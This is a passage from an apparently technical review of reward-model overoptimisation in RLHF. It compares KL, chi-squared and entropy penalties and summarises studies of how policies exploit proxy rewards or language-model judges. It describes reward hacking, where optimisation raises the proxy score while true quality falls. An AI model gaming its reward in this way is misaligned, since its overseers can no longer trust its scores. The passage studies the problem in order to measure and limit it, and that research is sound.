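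The results for chi-squared and KL penalties are closer. Chi-squared was far ahead in the gridworld, behind in the pandemic simulator when the penalty used states alone, and ahead by 0.13 for the language model, where the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a real designer couldn't observe the true reward. In their sweeps, chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice.

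For a language model that writes a single response, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when models hold long conversations and use tools.

Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to KL between occupancies, so moving the KL penalty from actions to states doesn't fix its weakness with heavy tails. This objection applies to the move to states but not to the use of chi-squared in the bound. Chi-squared was enormous for the policies in the heavy-tail table, and limiting it limits the error as long as the proxy's variance is finite.

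### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can push a proxy before it stops helping. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy models on its labels. With $d$ the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

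$$d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on things such as the size of the proxy and its training set. The curve rises at first and then falls. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, it peaks at a KL of 7.4 and is back where it started at 55.

The early rise is roughly what the identity predicts for bell-shaped rewards. In the example with variances 1 and 3, the target's true value is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ at every β. It never declines because the errors in that example are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors that depend on true value cause the decline Gao and colleagues saw, though they don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models Gao and colleagues used.

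Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. This is consistent with the identity, because the tilted target has the highest proxy reward among policies with the same KL, which doesn't guarantee a higher gold reward.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for response length didn't help and may have made the problem worse.

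More recent work adds the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons, the improvement in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. A sensible KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

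The formula predicts that the expected gold reward will plateau and not decline. In the proof, the proxy is the average reward given the comparisons, so more optimisation never lowers the expected gold reward. A decline is therefore a sign that the fitted reward model predicts higher rewards than its data support.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The tests couldn't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for the smallest proxy. They trained no policies, and instead chose among or reweighted 8,192 samples per prompt from the reference. A one-in-a-million response would appear in such a sample less than 1% of the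 time, but reinforcement learning can make that response common after finding it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but training with the judges that answered at once led to higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. In another test, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to how well it will judge the responses that a policy finds once it starts optimising.

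Weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the lowest value tried. This doesn't contradict the example at the start of the section, because a short run with a small β can stop long before it reaches the target. The gold ratings may also be somewhat unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the best gold rating began with the same line. A different judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, and in only 42 of 80 cases preferred those from training with judges that answered at once.

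### An entropy bonus in place of a reference

Some methods, such as SimPO, save memory by not using a reference policy. SimPO is a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of two responses, with a fixed target margin between them. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the core of SimPO follows from maximising reward plus entropy, just as DPO follows from maximising reward with a KL penalty. The derivation doesn't produce the per-token averaging or the margin, which are practical additions.

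With an entropy bonus, the reference distribution is uniform over all strings of tokens. Suppose responses have 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 100 tokens would make sense at each point. Nonsense then outnumbers sense by $500^{50}$ to one, so sensible responses need a reward advantage of 311β to be as likely in total as nonsense. Çağatan and Akgün divide the entropy term by the length of the response, which reduces this to 6.2β. Even then, only the reward makes nonsense less likely, whereas with a KL penalty the reference's tiny probability for nonsense does so too.

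They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, sampling new responses throughout training. At a learning rate where a KL penalty worked well, an entropy bonus of any weight led the models to exploit the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at every weight they tried, even at a twentieth of the original rate, and never beat the model it started from. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model was the least stable.

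Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the entropy term having no restoring force. A KL penalty grows as the model drifts and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus gives a larger reward to responses as they become less likely. The bonus does have a restoring force, but it pulls the model towards random strings instead of ordinary language. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the bonus's sign, so that training penalised entropy, the smallest model became stable at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed.

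SimPO nevertheless works well on fixed data. Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference policy's contribution to DPO's comparisons, averaged over each batch, stayed within a narrow range during training, so a constant margin may be an adequate substitute. But when the model writes its own responses, a constant margin can't penalise nonsense as the reference policy does.
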